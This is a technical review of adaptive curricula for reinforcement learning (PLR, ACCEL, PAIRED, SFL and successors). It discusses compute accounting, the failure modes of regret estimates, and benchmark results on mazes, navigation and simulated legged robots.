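Only the first three rows follow the equal-step rule. According to the published table's footnotes, the figures for PAIRED and ACCEL use older conventions so that readers can compare them with earlier libraries. For PAIRED, the older convention counts only the protagonist's steps, so the true total is twice the reported figure. For ACCEL, it counts a batch of replayed levels and the batch of edited levels that follows as one round. At a replay rate of 0.8, a round averages 1.8 batches, and 30,000 rounds come to about 440 million steps. ACCEL therefore used nearly twice as much simulation as the original PLR, but a reader who missed the footnotes might conclude that it matches PLR with the same number of steps.

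The three methods are statistically indistinguishable on equal budgets. The original PLR leads uniform randomization by 0.03, and uniform randomization leads robust PLR by the same amount. With ten runs each and this much variation between runs, the standard error of either difference is also about 0.03, so gaps of this size would often arise by chance. The experiment does rule out, for this code and these mazes, the large advantage that earlier papers reported.

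For 245.76 million steps, uniform randomization and the original PLR took 1.5 hours, robust PLR and ACCEL took 1.0 hour, and PAIRED took 1.7 hours. Robust PLR simulated as many steps as uniform randomization but made half as many network updates, so its shorter run time doesn't mean that it needs less compute to train a student.

The cost model from the previous section fits these figures well. If r is the time for all the rollouts and u the time for 30,000 updates, then

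r + u = 1.5 and r + u/2 = 1.0, so r = 0.5 and u = 1.0.

ACCEL makes about 13,300 updates at this budget, so the model predicts 0.94 hours, close to the reported 1.0. PAIRED's two students together make 30,000, which gives 1.5 hours before adding the generator. Robust PLR would need 2r + u = 2.0 hours to make 30,000 updates under the same model. With the same code on the same GPU, robust PLR takes a third less time than uniform randomization at equal steps and a third more at equal updates. These estimates are approximate because the run times are rounded and include periodic testing and logging.

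### The baseline also improved

Stricter accounting explains only part of the reversal, because it does not affect uniform randomization. Uniform randomization made 30,000 updates on 246 million steps in both minimax and JaxUED, but its solve rate on the same test suite was 0.55 in minimax and 0.69 in JaxUED. In the older code that minimax replaced, it was 0.62. The choice of implementation alone can therefore change the solve rate of uniform randomization by 0.14, which is more than robust PLR's 0.09 lead over it in the older code.

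Robust PLR scored 0.09 above uniform randomization in the older code but 0.03 below it in JaxUED. Of this 0.12 change, 0.07 comes from uniform randomization's higher score and 0.05 from robust PLR's lower score. Halving the updates probably contributed to robust PLR's lower score, but other differences in the code may have as well.

Coward and colleagues point to a difference in how uniform randomization handles unfinished episodes. In PLR-style code, every batch starts on a new set of levels and runs for a fixed number of steps. If an episode ends early, the student starts the same level again, and the extra attempts make the level's score more accurate. The student never finishes an episode that is still running when the batch ends.

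A student that takes 100 steps to solve a maze completes two attempts in a 256-step rollout and gets 56 steps into a third. The next batch starts elsewhere, so the student never reaches the end of the third attempt, where it would have received the reward. PPO can still use those 56 steps, which are 22% of the rollout, by substituting the value function's prediction for the missing outcome, but a prediction is a worse training signal than a real result. Long attempts are also more likely than short ones to be cut off, and the hardest test mazes require long routes.

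Earlier libraries ran uniform randomization through the same code as PLR, so it had this limitation too. JaxUED gives uniform randomization a separate training loop, where an unfinished episode continues into the next batch and a new random level starts after each finished episode. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, and Coward and colleagues describe the PLR approach as "potentially flawed".

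No reported experiment isolates the effect of carrying unfinished episodes over to the next batch, so its share of the baseline's improvement is unknown. JaxUED's curricula still use fixed-length batches. If unfinished episodes hurt training as much as the baseline's improvement suggests, PLR might also improve by carrying them over, and JaxUED's comparison would then understate what a curriculum can do.

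Results within the minimax library are similarly sensitive to the code. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the student's memory network with a faster type, robust PLR's solve rate fell from 0.82 to 0.68, while that of uniform randomization rose from 0.55 to 0.58. The curriculum's lead shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 with no change in the budget or the levels. The published solve rates also differ, presumably because of a revision. Coward and colleagues quote 0.70 for robust PLR in minimax and 0.73 for ACCEL, while the minimax paper now gives 0.82 and 0.83.

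### How many walls the random mazes have

The interior of a training maze has 169 cells. A limit of 25 walls leaves at least 85% of them open, so random levels look like rooms with scattered obstacles. A limit of 60 allows walls in up to 36% of the cells, so some random levels contain corridors and dead ends like those in the test mazes. The limit also affects PLR, which can only replay levels that random sampling has produced.

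In the 2021 results, robust PLR had a clear lead at 25 walls and the methods converged at 50, as one would expect if a curriculum helps most where useful levels are rare and worth searching for. In JaxUED's results, however, uniform randomization had the highest average with a limit of 25 walls, and every method in the table did worse than with 60. Coward and colleagues call uniform randomization's advantage at 25 significant. It is unmistakable against PAIRED, but the lead over the original PLR is 0.07 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is weak evidence.

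These two experiments also show that the budget can't be the whole explanation. Both had a 25-wall limit, counted scoring rollouts toward the budget, and stopped at about 250 million steps. In 2021, robust PLR had a higher average return than uniform randomization, 0.6 against 0.4. In 2024, it had a lower solve rate, 0.46 against 0.54. The test mazes and measures differ somewhat, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the ranking reversed under the same accounting rule, most likely because of differences in implementation.

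The car-racing result has held up better so far, in that stricter accounting cannot weaken it. Robust PLR outperformed uniform randomization there at equal steps, with half the updates and the same training time. Jiang and colleagues had also chosen the PPO settings for that task using uniform randomization, which should have helped the baseline. However, JaxUED has no racing task, so its implementation of uniform randomization does not provide a second test of the result.

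### A checklist for a fair comparison

A reader can check most of the following from a paper's appendix.

- The paper states its budget in environment steps as well as updates. Where it doesn't, the graphs typically have "updates" or "iterations" on the horizontal axis, and the reader has to multiply by the rollout length and the number of parallel environments to find the steps. Budgets remain a neglected subject: *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) criticizes current methods for assuming unrestricted interaction between student and teacher.

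- The count includes every rollout: scoring rollouts, edited levels and second students. A warning sign is a table in which robust PLR and uniform randomization have the same number of both updates and steps. With equal batches this is impossible unless the count leaves out the scoring. Exceptions may appear only in footnotes, as in JaxUED.

- The baseline gets as much care as the curriculum. An unequal comparison often has an appendix with a long list of settings tried for the curriculum and none for uniform randomization, or it copies the baseline's scores from an earlier paper. In the ACCEL maze experiments, for example, the PAIRED scores come from the 2021 study, where training lasted about 30,000 updates instead of 20,000. A quick test is to look up how the same baseline scored in other libraries. A solve rate of 0.55 is less impressive to beat once someone else has reached 0.69.

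- The experiment varies the base distribution. A paper that omits this reports results for a single wall limit or range of terrain, possibly the one where its method looks best. The distributions should also match. PAIRED's original advantage came from a comparison between 50 walls and 25, and the curriculum may have an easier starting point than the baseline, as when ACCEL begins with empty rooms.

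- There are enough training runs to detect the difference. Papers sometimes report hundreds of test attempts from only three or five trained students, which measures those students precisely but says little about how the next one would turn out. With the variation between runs in JaxUED, a gap of 0.03 between robust PLR and uniform randomization would need nearly 50 runs of each method to reach two standard errors. Ten runs can reliably detect only gaps several times that size.

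- Nobody used the test levels for tuning. The sign of a problem is the same level name in both the tuning section and the results. Dennis and colleagues used separate validation mazes, but the maze experiments for robust PLR and ACCEL both chose settings by performance on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, then included all three in the final test. This seems to have done little harm. Without those three, the ACCEL study's average solve rates are 0.63 for uniform randomization, 0.72 for robust PLR and 0.89 for ACCEL, almost the same as before. Several of the remaining mazes are close variants of the ones used for tuning, though, so they aren't a fully independent check.

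## When regret estimates fail, and what the repairs cost

Rollouts used to score levels are worth the compute only if the scores identify levels the student can learn from. PLR and ACCEL usually score levels by positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), the two regret estimates introduced with robust PLR. Rutherford and colleagues found that both often give high scores to levels the student has already mastered. This may partly explain why robust PLR did no better than uniform randomization in JaxUED.

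### How the two estimates work

If V(oₜ) is the return that the value function predicts at step t, the one-step error is

δₜ = Rₜ + γ · V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

where Rₜ is the reward at that step. A positive error means that things went better than predicted. For an episode of T steps, the two scores are

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ , 0 )

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) ).

The inner sum in PVL adds the errors from step t onwards, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors lose weight. Taking the maximum with 0 sets negative sums to 0. In MaxMC, R_max is the student's best return so far on the level.

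A student that sees only a few cells may predict the same return in two very different mazes. In this invented example, the student predicts 0.6 throughout both, R_max equals the best possible return, and γ and λ are close to 1.

| Maze | R_max | Success rate | True regret | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, goal just around the corner | 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Hard, long route | 0.72 | 33% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

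Both scores rank the mazes in the wrong order. The easy maze keeps its high score as long as the prediction stays too low, even though the student has nothing left to learn there.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection to each formula. PVL sets errors to zero when the student does worse than it expected, which tends to happen on difficult levels. MaxMC's R_max is meaningful only after at least one good attempt, and good attempts are rare on the hardest levels.

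### A test on 2,500 navigation levels

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, where a simulated wheeled robot crosses an 11-metre square map using laser range readings. Using their best student trained by PLR with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bins by the student's success rate. They ran the student again on every level, for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and compared the scores with success rate and learnability.

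MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside useful ones. Because these correlations are so small, the test is stronger evidence that the scores carry little information than that they track success. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, since it has to predict returns from a very limited view of the map.

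The contents of the replay buffers are more telling. These figures are averages over training. Learnability can't exceed 0.25.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Random levels with the highest learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

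The levels in the buffers were hardly more learnable than random ones. The buffers did contain fewer levels that the student never solved, many of which were probably impossible, but the scoring didn't find the levels at the edge of the student's ability.

A practitioner who logs only the scores will miss this, because errors in the value function keep the scores above zero. Counting walls doesn't help either, because ACCEL's navigation levels generally had the most walls, yet its students solved nearly everything in the buffer. A more useful check is to run the student ten times on each of a hundred buffer levels and a hundred random ones every few hundred updates. If the median success rate in the buffer is close to 1 and the buffer levels' learnability is no higher than that of the random levels, random numbers could replace the scores and save the compute used to calculate them.

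### Sampling for Learnability, step by step

Rutherford and colleagues propose a repair, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which measures the success rate p directly instead of using the value function. The product p(1 − p) is meant to approximate the expected gain, since p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement.

1. Draw N random levels.
2. Run the current student for L steps on each, without training on any of it.
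3. Compute p(1 − p) for every level and keep the top K.
4. Perform T policy updates. In each batch, a fraction ρ of the levels comes from the top K and the rest are new random levels.
5. Discard the old selection and start again.

The default settings are N = 5,000, L = 2,000, K = 1,000, T = 50 and ρ = 0.5, so each refresh simulates 10 million steps. The number of training steps between refreshes depends on the task. Rutherford and colleagues also changed several defaults, and the table uses the settings from their experiments.

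| Task | Scoring steps per refresh | Training steps between refreshes | Total simulation compared with uniform randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav | 10 million | 6.6 million | 2.5× |
| Minigrid mazes | 50 million | 6.6 million | 8.6× |
| XLand-Minigrid | 203 million | 134 million | 2.5× |

The last row assumes that SFL refreshes its levels every four rounds of 128 updates, the most plausible reading of the settings. Over a full maze run, SFL trains on about 295 million steps and uses another 2.25 billion to score levels. By this count, it uses far more steps than robust PLR or ACCEL.

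The run times give the opposite ranking. Each entry is the time in minutes on one L40S GPU.

| Method | JaxNav, one robot | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 42 | 28 |
| Original PLR | 42 | 29 |
| ACCEL, training on every batch | 42 | 29 |
| SFL | 46 | 29 |
| Robust PLR | 84 | 39 |
| Robust ACCEL | 98 | 34 |

SFL adds little run time because it scores thousands of levels at once. On this hardware, running 25,000 environments in parallel takes about as long as running a few hundred, so run time depends more on the number of consecutive steps than on the total. In JaxNav, 50 updates take 50 × 512 = 25,600 consecutive steps and a refresh adds 2,000, or 8%. Measured run time rose by 10%. Robust PLR scores levels in batches of only 256, which doubles the number of consecutive steps, and its run time also doubled.

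If every step takes the same amount of time, as with physical robots, an SFL student given as many steps as one trained with uniform randomization would get 40% as many updates in JaxNav and 12% as many in the mazes. Even on GPUs, SFL can be much slower. In runs by Monette and colleagues, it took 9.3 hours on XLand-Minigrid, compared with 2.7 hours for uniform randomization.

Settings that use less compute reduce the benefit. In tests with three runs per setting, students did worse when Rutherford and colleagues scored fewer levels per refresh or waited longer between refreshes.

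### Results on average levels and on the worst ones

The main comparison covers four tasks. XLand-Minigrid is a grid world whose rules and goal change from task to task and are drawn from a set of three million. None of the comparisons held the number of simulated steps equal.

| Task | Budget held equal | Runs per method | Average performance | Worst levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | Run time | 10 | Similar on random levels | SFL best |
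| JaxNav, four robots | Updates | 5 | SFL best | – |
| Minigrid | Updates | 10 | Mostly similar on hand-made mazes | SFL best |
| XLand-Minigrid | Run time | 5 | SFL best | SFL best |

Of the four tasks, the one with four robots is the least fair to SFL's rivals. An SFL run took 25 hours on one type of GPU and an ACCEL run took 18, so SFL had 38% more time. The older curricula did no better than uniform randomization on this task. In Minigrid, methods given the same number of updates also took nearly the same time.

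The last column uses the CVaR of success on 10,000 solvable levels. At 1%, the score is the mean success rate on each student's 100 worst levels, and at 100% it is the mean over all levels. With one robot, all the methods scored about the same at 100% and differed only at lower percentages. This is consistent with the JaxUED results, where average solve rates on hand-drawn mazes hardly differed. A developer who cares only about typical levels may therefore gain nothing from the extra simulation, but one who cares about rare failures might benefit.

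The difference also depends on how hard the levels are. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls, the methods performed almost equally well in Minigrid. SFL still led in JaxNav, where even open maps require careful steering.

CVaR covers only the part of the level space that random sampling reaches. A type of level that occurs once in 100,000 draws has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000, so a student could fail on all such levels and still score well. The minimax regret guarantee is supposed to cover these levels too.

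### What happens with near-true regret

To find out whether the theory or the estimates were at fault, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle. It follows the same procedure as SFL but draws only solvable levels and scores them by failure rate, 1 − p. On a solvable level, this is close to regret, apart from the time the robot takes to arrive. The oracle was the only method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-made ones.

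This result supports regret as a target, but it doesn't show that a developer can get the same benefit with the same resources. The oracle is told in advance which levels are solvable. Without that information it did badly, because it picked impossible levels, as a return-minimizing teacher does. A path search can check whether a maze is solvable, but few realistic tasks have such a test.

The oracle also benefits from SFL's large pool of candidates. Rutherford and colleagues separated the two effects by swapping the scores. PLR and ACCEL improved with learnability in place of MaxMC, but SFL with learnability still beat every other combination, so both the score and the wide search help. Even a crude version of SFL that treats all levels with a success rate between 0 and 1 as equally good outperformed the older curricula in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than the full method. Developers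 of language models apply similar filters to training prompts.

Monette and colleagues also tested exact regret in Minigrid, where the program can compute it. Their method had the best results on the worst levels when it used regret, ahead of the version that used learnability.

SFL fails in tasks where random sampling produces almost no levels that the student solves only some of the time. In the log, the average learnability of the selected levels would fall well below 0.2, and most candidates would have a success rate of exactly 0 or 1. SFL as published also requires deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure.

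### When the highest regret can't be reduced

More accurate regret estimates would worsen another problem, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation. The teacher gets stuck on levels whose regret can't fall, as in the T-mazes.

A clear example is a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. On half of the random levels, the student can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for choosing that lever and −1 for any other. On the other half the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. The student can do no better than guess on hidden levels, which earns −9.7 on average, so its regret stays at 19.7. Regret on visible levels never exceeds 2. Robust PLR with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Its students satisfied the minimax regret criterion but failed on visible levels, where they only had to read the answer.

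The repair, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), trains in stages, starting with ordinary robust PLR. After a set number of replay rounds (1,000 in the maze version), ReMiDi starts a new buffer and rejects any level that the student can't tell apart from a level in an earlier buffer. It also stops updating the student on stretches of play that look the same as those earlier levels, so the student keeps what it learned there. Beukman and colleagues prove that if each stage reaches equilibrium, the policy keeps its minimax regret guarantee and its worst regret on the remaining levels never increases.

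In the lever game, students trained with ReMiDi solved every visible level and did as well as those trained with robust PLR on the hidden ones. In another test, four simulated robots had to walk on some levels and guess an unobservable action on others, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The four-legged robot's walking return averaged 257 after training with ReMiDi and −50 after training with robust PLR.

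ReMiDi has to check whether levels look alike, which takes a lot of simulation. For every action on a new level, the program performs the same action in every level of the earlier buffers and compares the observations. The maze version uses four buffers of 256 levels, so by the last stage each step on a new level requires up to 768 additional simulation steps. The comparison works only if the simulator is deterministic or the program can fix its random seed.

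Few developers need these repairs yet. According to Beukman and colleagues, stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can usually do well on all the levels and partly because the usual regret estimates are too inexact to keep the teacher on the same few. Scoring levels by learnability instead of regret also offers some protection. A student that guesses at random solves a T-maze half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability. If it settles on always turning left, it solves each T-maze either always or never, and learnability falls to 0. Regret on the mazes it gets wrong would rise from 1 to 2, so a teacher using regret would return to them.

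Stagnation is easy to recognize in a log that records the type of each replayed level. In the T-maze experiment, T-mazes were half of the random levels but nearly all of the replayed levels. Their scores also stay high no matter how often the student plays them.

### A better estimate and a more expensive generator

Mead and colleagues propose a regret estimate called maximized negative advantage (MNA), which looks for the point in an attempt where things were going best. For a stretch of n steps starting at step t, it computes

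Gₜ = max over j ≤ n of [ rewards in the first j steps + γʲ · V(sₜ₊ⱼ) ] − [ rewards in all n steps + γⁿ · V(sₜ₊ₙ) ],

where j starts at 0. Suppose the student picks up a key and its predicted return rises to 0.7, but it then wanders off and the prediction falls to 0.1. Ignoring discounting, Gₜ is 0.6. If the predictions are accurate and the task is deterministic, at least 0.7 was within reach, because a better student could have made the same moves up to that point and then continued well. MNA averages these gaps over different values of n and over the whole attempt. It then sets the score to 0 for any level that the student has never solved, since an overoptimistic value function would otherwise give impossible levels high scores.

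MNA uses rollouts that the teacher already has, so it adds almost no compute to PLR or ACCEL. Mead and colleagues tested it on ordinary mazes, on mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. The figures are average solve rates on hand-made levels, with eight runs per method.

| Method | Mazes | Key mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 21×21 | Sokoban |
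|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | 0.02 |
| PLR, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | 0.13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | 0.36 |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

In the key mazes, a poor regret estimate made PLR perform far worse than uniform randomization. The student can reach the goal without the key in most random mazes of this kind, but every test maze requires it. PLR with PVL solved 3% of the test mazes, and changing only the score raised this to 84%. The warning sign in a log would be a buffer full of levels on which the student never opens the door.

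ACCEL solved 51% of the Sokoban levels with MaxMC and 21% with MNA, so MNA is not the best choice for every task. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better when a large share of the solvable random levels are already difficult. A developer with a new task would have to try both, which adds tuning runs.

The last row is their new generator, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation). PAIRED's generator gets a single reward for a whole maze, which gives little information about which walls mattered. DEGen starts with an empty level and fills in cells only when they come into the student's view. The program can then reward the generator for what happens soon after each choice, and the generator makes no choices about cells the student never sees.

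Training with DEGen took 26 hours per run on ordinary mazes, compared with 11 for uniform randomization, 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. On 17×17 key mazes it solved 78%, about the same as PLR with MNA at 77%. It did better only on 21×21 mazes, where random sampling seldom produces a level that requires the key. Mead and colleagues didn't give PLR the extra time that DEGen used, so it is unclear how much of the gap PLR could have closed.

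The paper describes the comparison as one at equal student updates, but the run times suggest otherwise. Robust PLR took 7 hours and uniform randomization took 11, which is possible only if PLR made fewer updates. The times fit JaxUED's convention, which counts scoring batches towards the budget. If PLR made half as many updates as uniform randomization and ACCEL a third, the cost model used earlier predicts 5.4 hours for ACCEL, close to the reported 5.7. DEGen's lead over the replay methods would then be partly due to more training. This reading also strengthens the case for MNA, since PLR would have beaten uniform randomization by 0.16 on ordinary mazes with the same simulation, half the updates and 39% less time.

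### Changing how the teacher learns

Two other repairs change the teacher and either leave the choice of score open or replace it. NCC, an algorithm by Monette and colleagues, stores a probability for each of 4,000 levels and takes small gradient steps that shift probability towards high-scoring levels. A bonus for spreading out the probabilities prevents the teacher from putting all the probability on a single level. A developer can watch for that failure by logging how many levels account for most of the probability.

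With learnability as the score, NCC took 30% longer than uniform randomization on XLand-Minigrid and did considerably better than earlier methods. On Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds, it took 61% longer than uniform randomization. It performed about as well there as Monette and colleagues' extension of SFL to tasks without a clear success or failure, which took only 29% longer than uniform randomization. The convergence proof covers regret but not learnability, so it doesn't apply to these results.

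*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* addresses the case where the teacher can set only a limited number of levels. Its method, SHED, tests the student on a fixed set of evaluation levels, and the teacher uses the results to pick the next training level. The teacher's reward is the student's total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. A record of these results would also show forgetting, as a drop on some levels while others improve.

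Training the teacher is the compute-intensive part, because each of its practice episodes takes a new student through a whole sequence of levels. SHED reduces the number of real episodes by training a diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images, to produce artificial records of how students respond to levels. In the experiments, SHED outperformed its baselines with fewer interactions between teacher and student.

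Once trained, the teacher can serve any number of students, so training one is worthwhile only for a developer who trains many. For example, if training the teacher takes as much compute as 50 student runs and then saves 20% of each later run, the developer breaks even after 250 students.

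## Results on simulated legged robots

Roboticists already train legged robots with a hand-designed terrain curriculum that adapts to the student and needs no scoring rollouts, so an adversarial curriculum should be compared with that as well as with random sampling. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a benchmark that compares both kinds of curriculum and three kinds of randomization on five simulated quadrupeds.

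The robots are Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. The eight level parameters set the height and wavelength of bumps, the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. Every method trains the same PPO student, which gets no view of the ground ahead. The budget is 300 million environment steps on W01-TEK and 1 billion on the other robots. The benchmark runs each of the fourteen methods five times per robot, for a total of 350 training runs. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance from its starting point.

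Lowering the difficulty setting d makes any level flatter. At d = 0.25, a level with a 12° slope and 4 cm stairs becomes one with a 3° slope and 1 cm stairs. Full-range randomization trains on levels at d = 1, the easy version at d = 0.1, and the mixed version at a random d for each level.

The other methods are the terrain curriculum, robust PLR, four versions each of ACCEL and PAIRED, and a method labelled SFL. The method labelled SFL is robust PLR with learnability as its score, without SFL's large pool of candidate levels.

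### The terrain curriculum

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues introduced the terrain curriculum in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Thousands of simulated robots train at once, each on one type of terrain at one difficulty. A robot that walks past the edge of its terrain starts the next episode on a harder one. The rule needs no tuning and has "near-zero processing cost". It only moves each robot along a scale of difficulty that a person has defined, and doesn't search for the student's weaknesses.

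The benchmark's version divides the robots into 256 groups of 32. Each group keeps one random layout for the whole run, but its difficulty can change between 0 and 1 in increments of 0.1. The difficulty goes up one increment when at least half the group's robots succeed. Otherwise, it goes down one if the robots cover less than half the distance they were told to walk. A group that moves past the top difficulty restarts at a random one. Every simulated step is also used for training.

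### What a place in the top group means

Gilewicz and colleagues test the students on three sets of random levels, at d = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a held-out set of structured terrain such as staircases and trenches. For each robot and set, the top group is the method with the best average plus every method not significantly below it (p ≥ 0.05 in a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances). With five robots and four sets, there are 20 top groups.

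With only five runs per method, an erratic method can stay in a top group because its average is uncertain. On W01-TEK at d = 0.25, where the leader solved 91.2% of levels, the top group includes a PAIRED variant that averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points, but excludes easy randomization, which averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

The tests also aren't corrected for multiple comparisons. Comparing 13 methods with the leader in 20 cases takes 260 tests, so about 13 would be significant by chance even if all methods were equal, and probably more, since the leader is ahead partly by luck. The 20 cases aren't independent either, because the sets at d = 0.25 and d = 0.5 use the same layouts.

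Small differences in how many top groups a method is in therefore mean little. The terrain curriculum is in 13 and ACCEL is in 11, but ACCEL has a slightly better average rank on the held-out suite. Full-range randomization is in none, and on most robots its shortfall is too large to be explained by the statistics.

### Random levels and held-out terrain

The table gives success rates in percent on Go1 and Barkour. The random levels are at d = 0.25.

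| Method | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out | Top groups (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 0 |
| Randomization, easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 | 4 |
| Randomization, mixed | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 7 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 | 13 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
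| Robust PLR, learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 | 11 |
| ACCEL, learning progress | 64.0 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 30.1 | 7 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 1 |

On random levels, easy randomization does about as well as any other method on both robots, without using a buffer, scores or adaptation. A ceiling effect explains part of the tie on Go1. Some test commands send the robot along a curve, so even perfect walking would cover the required distance on only about 70% of Go1's levels. The methods also tie on Barkour, where the ceiling is about 95%.

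Easy randomization also helped on the full-difficulty set, which suggests that its advantage at d = 0.25 doesn't come only from the similarity between those levels and its training levels. On Go1, students trained only at d = 0.1 solved 13.2% of full-difficulty levels, compared with 3.9% for students trained on the full-difficulty distribution itself. The terrain curriculum reached 19.1%. Most of the practice seems to be wasted when the robot falls on nearly every level.

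The methods rank differently on held-out terrain than on random levels. Easy randomization and the terrain curriculum are within a point on random levels, but the terrain curriculum leads by 7 points on Go1's held-out suite and by more than 14 on Barkour's. At d = 0.1, upward stairs are at most half a centimetre high, while the held-out staircases have steps of 2 to 8 cm (both scaled to the robot's size). Barkour students from easy randomization could walk down slopes of about 11°, compared with 19° for those from the terrain curriculum. Robust PLR with learnability is far behind on Barkour's random levels but has the best average on Barkour's held-out suite.

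For Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that performs best on random levels is not the one that performs best on held-out terrain. A developer who tested only on the training distribution could conclude that curating levels is pointless, or choose the wrong curriculum.

The results on Spot and Go2 are less informative. On Spot, all fourteen methods scored within 3.8 points of one another at d = 0.25, and in some Go2 runs the robot never learned to walk, which makes the Go2 averages unreliable. On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising at 1 billion steps, so the rankings might change with longer training.

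### What the easy-start controls isolate

ACCEL begins with easy levels, and it selects and edits levels according to the student's scores. Full-range randomization does neither, so comparing it with ACCEL doesn't show which of the two helped. Comparisons with easy and mixed randomization can separate the two effects, because these methods change the distribution of levels without using information about the student. The next table shows ACCEL's lead over each kind of randomization on the held-out suite, in percentage points.

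| Robot | Lead over full range | Lead over easy | Lead over mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 5.0 | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Go1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Go2 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Barkour | 16.0 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| Spot | 7.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 |

Averaged over the robots, ACCEL's lead falls from 11 points to 3 when mixed randomization replaces the full-range baseline, so most of its apparent advantage is available without extra compute or samples. The remaining lead looks real on Go2 and Spot, where it is at least five standard errors, but is less certain on Go1 and Barkour. On random levels at d = 0.25, ACCEL does 5 to 8 points worse than easy randomization on Go1, Go2 and Barkour.

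The size of the correction depends on how badly the full range suits the robot. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the ranges on W01-TEK so that its levels would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible. On that robot, full-range randomization is only 7 points behind the best method at d = 0.25. They then used the same ranges, scaled for size, on the other robots, where the best method solves at most 19% of full-difficulty levels. A developer would normally narrow the range there.

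Two other comparisons show that adapting to the student can still help. Robust PLR samples the same levels as full-range randomization but beats it by 11 points on Go1 and 13 on Barkour, with a fifth less training. It has no significant advantage on the other three robots. The terrain curriculum and mixed randomization both scale down random layouts to vary their difficulty, but only the terrain curriculum adjusts the difficulty to the student. This adjustment raises success from 36% to 60% on Barkour's random levels but makes almost no difference on Go1's.

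Parker-Holder and colleagues' older BipedalWalker results lack these controls. ACCEL beat full-range randomization by 80 points without an easy start, and an easy start added another 62. Nobody knows how much of that 62-point gain plain randomization over easy terrain would have matched.

### What the runs cost

For methods outside the PAIRED family, a run took 0.5 to 0.9 hours on an H100 GPU, depending on the robot and hardly at all on the method. Every method in the benchmark gets the same number of environment steps, but methods with a buffer use about a fifth to a quarter of them for scoring rollouts instead of training. On Go1, ACCEL trained on 786 million of its 1 billion steps, while all three kinds of randomization and the terrain curriculum trained on every step.

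Gilewicz and colleagues' version of ACCEL takes about 1.25 batches per update, compared with 2.25 for the published version, because it scores edits only in the batches that robust PLR would have used for new levels.

The low overhead also limits how many levels a curriculum can search. On Go1, each batch has 256 levels and takes 2.46 million steps, so a run fits about 400 batches. ACCEL's scoring batches cover roughly 22,000 levels, compared with about 3 million for robust PLR in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Eight terrain parameters need less searching than a maze does, but the benchmark provides little evidence about what a curriculum could find if it scored many more levels.

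PAIRED and its variants, which train a second student, took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as the other methods. PAIRED itself showed no benefit from the extra time except on Spot. On each of the other four robots, it was outside the top group and did worse than robust PLR.

### Regret-based curricula when the physics varies

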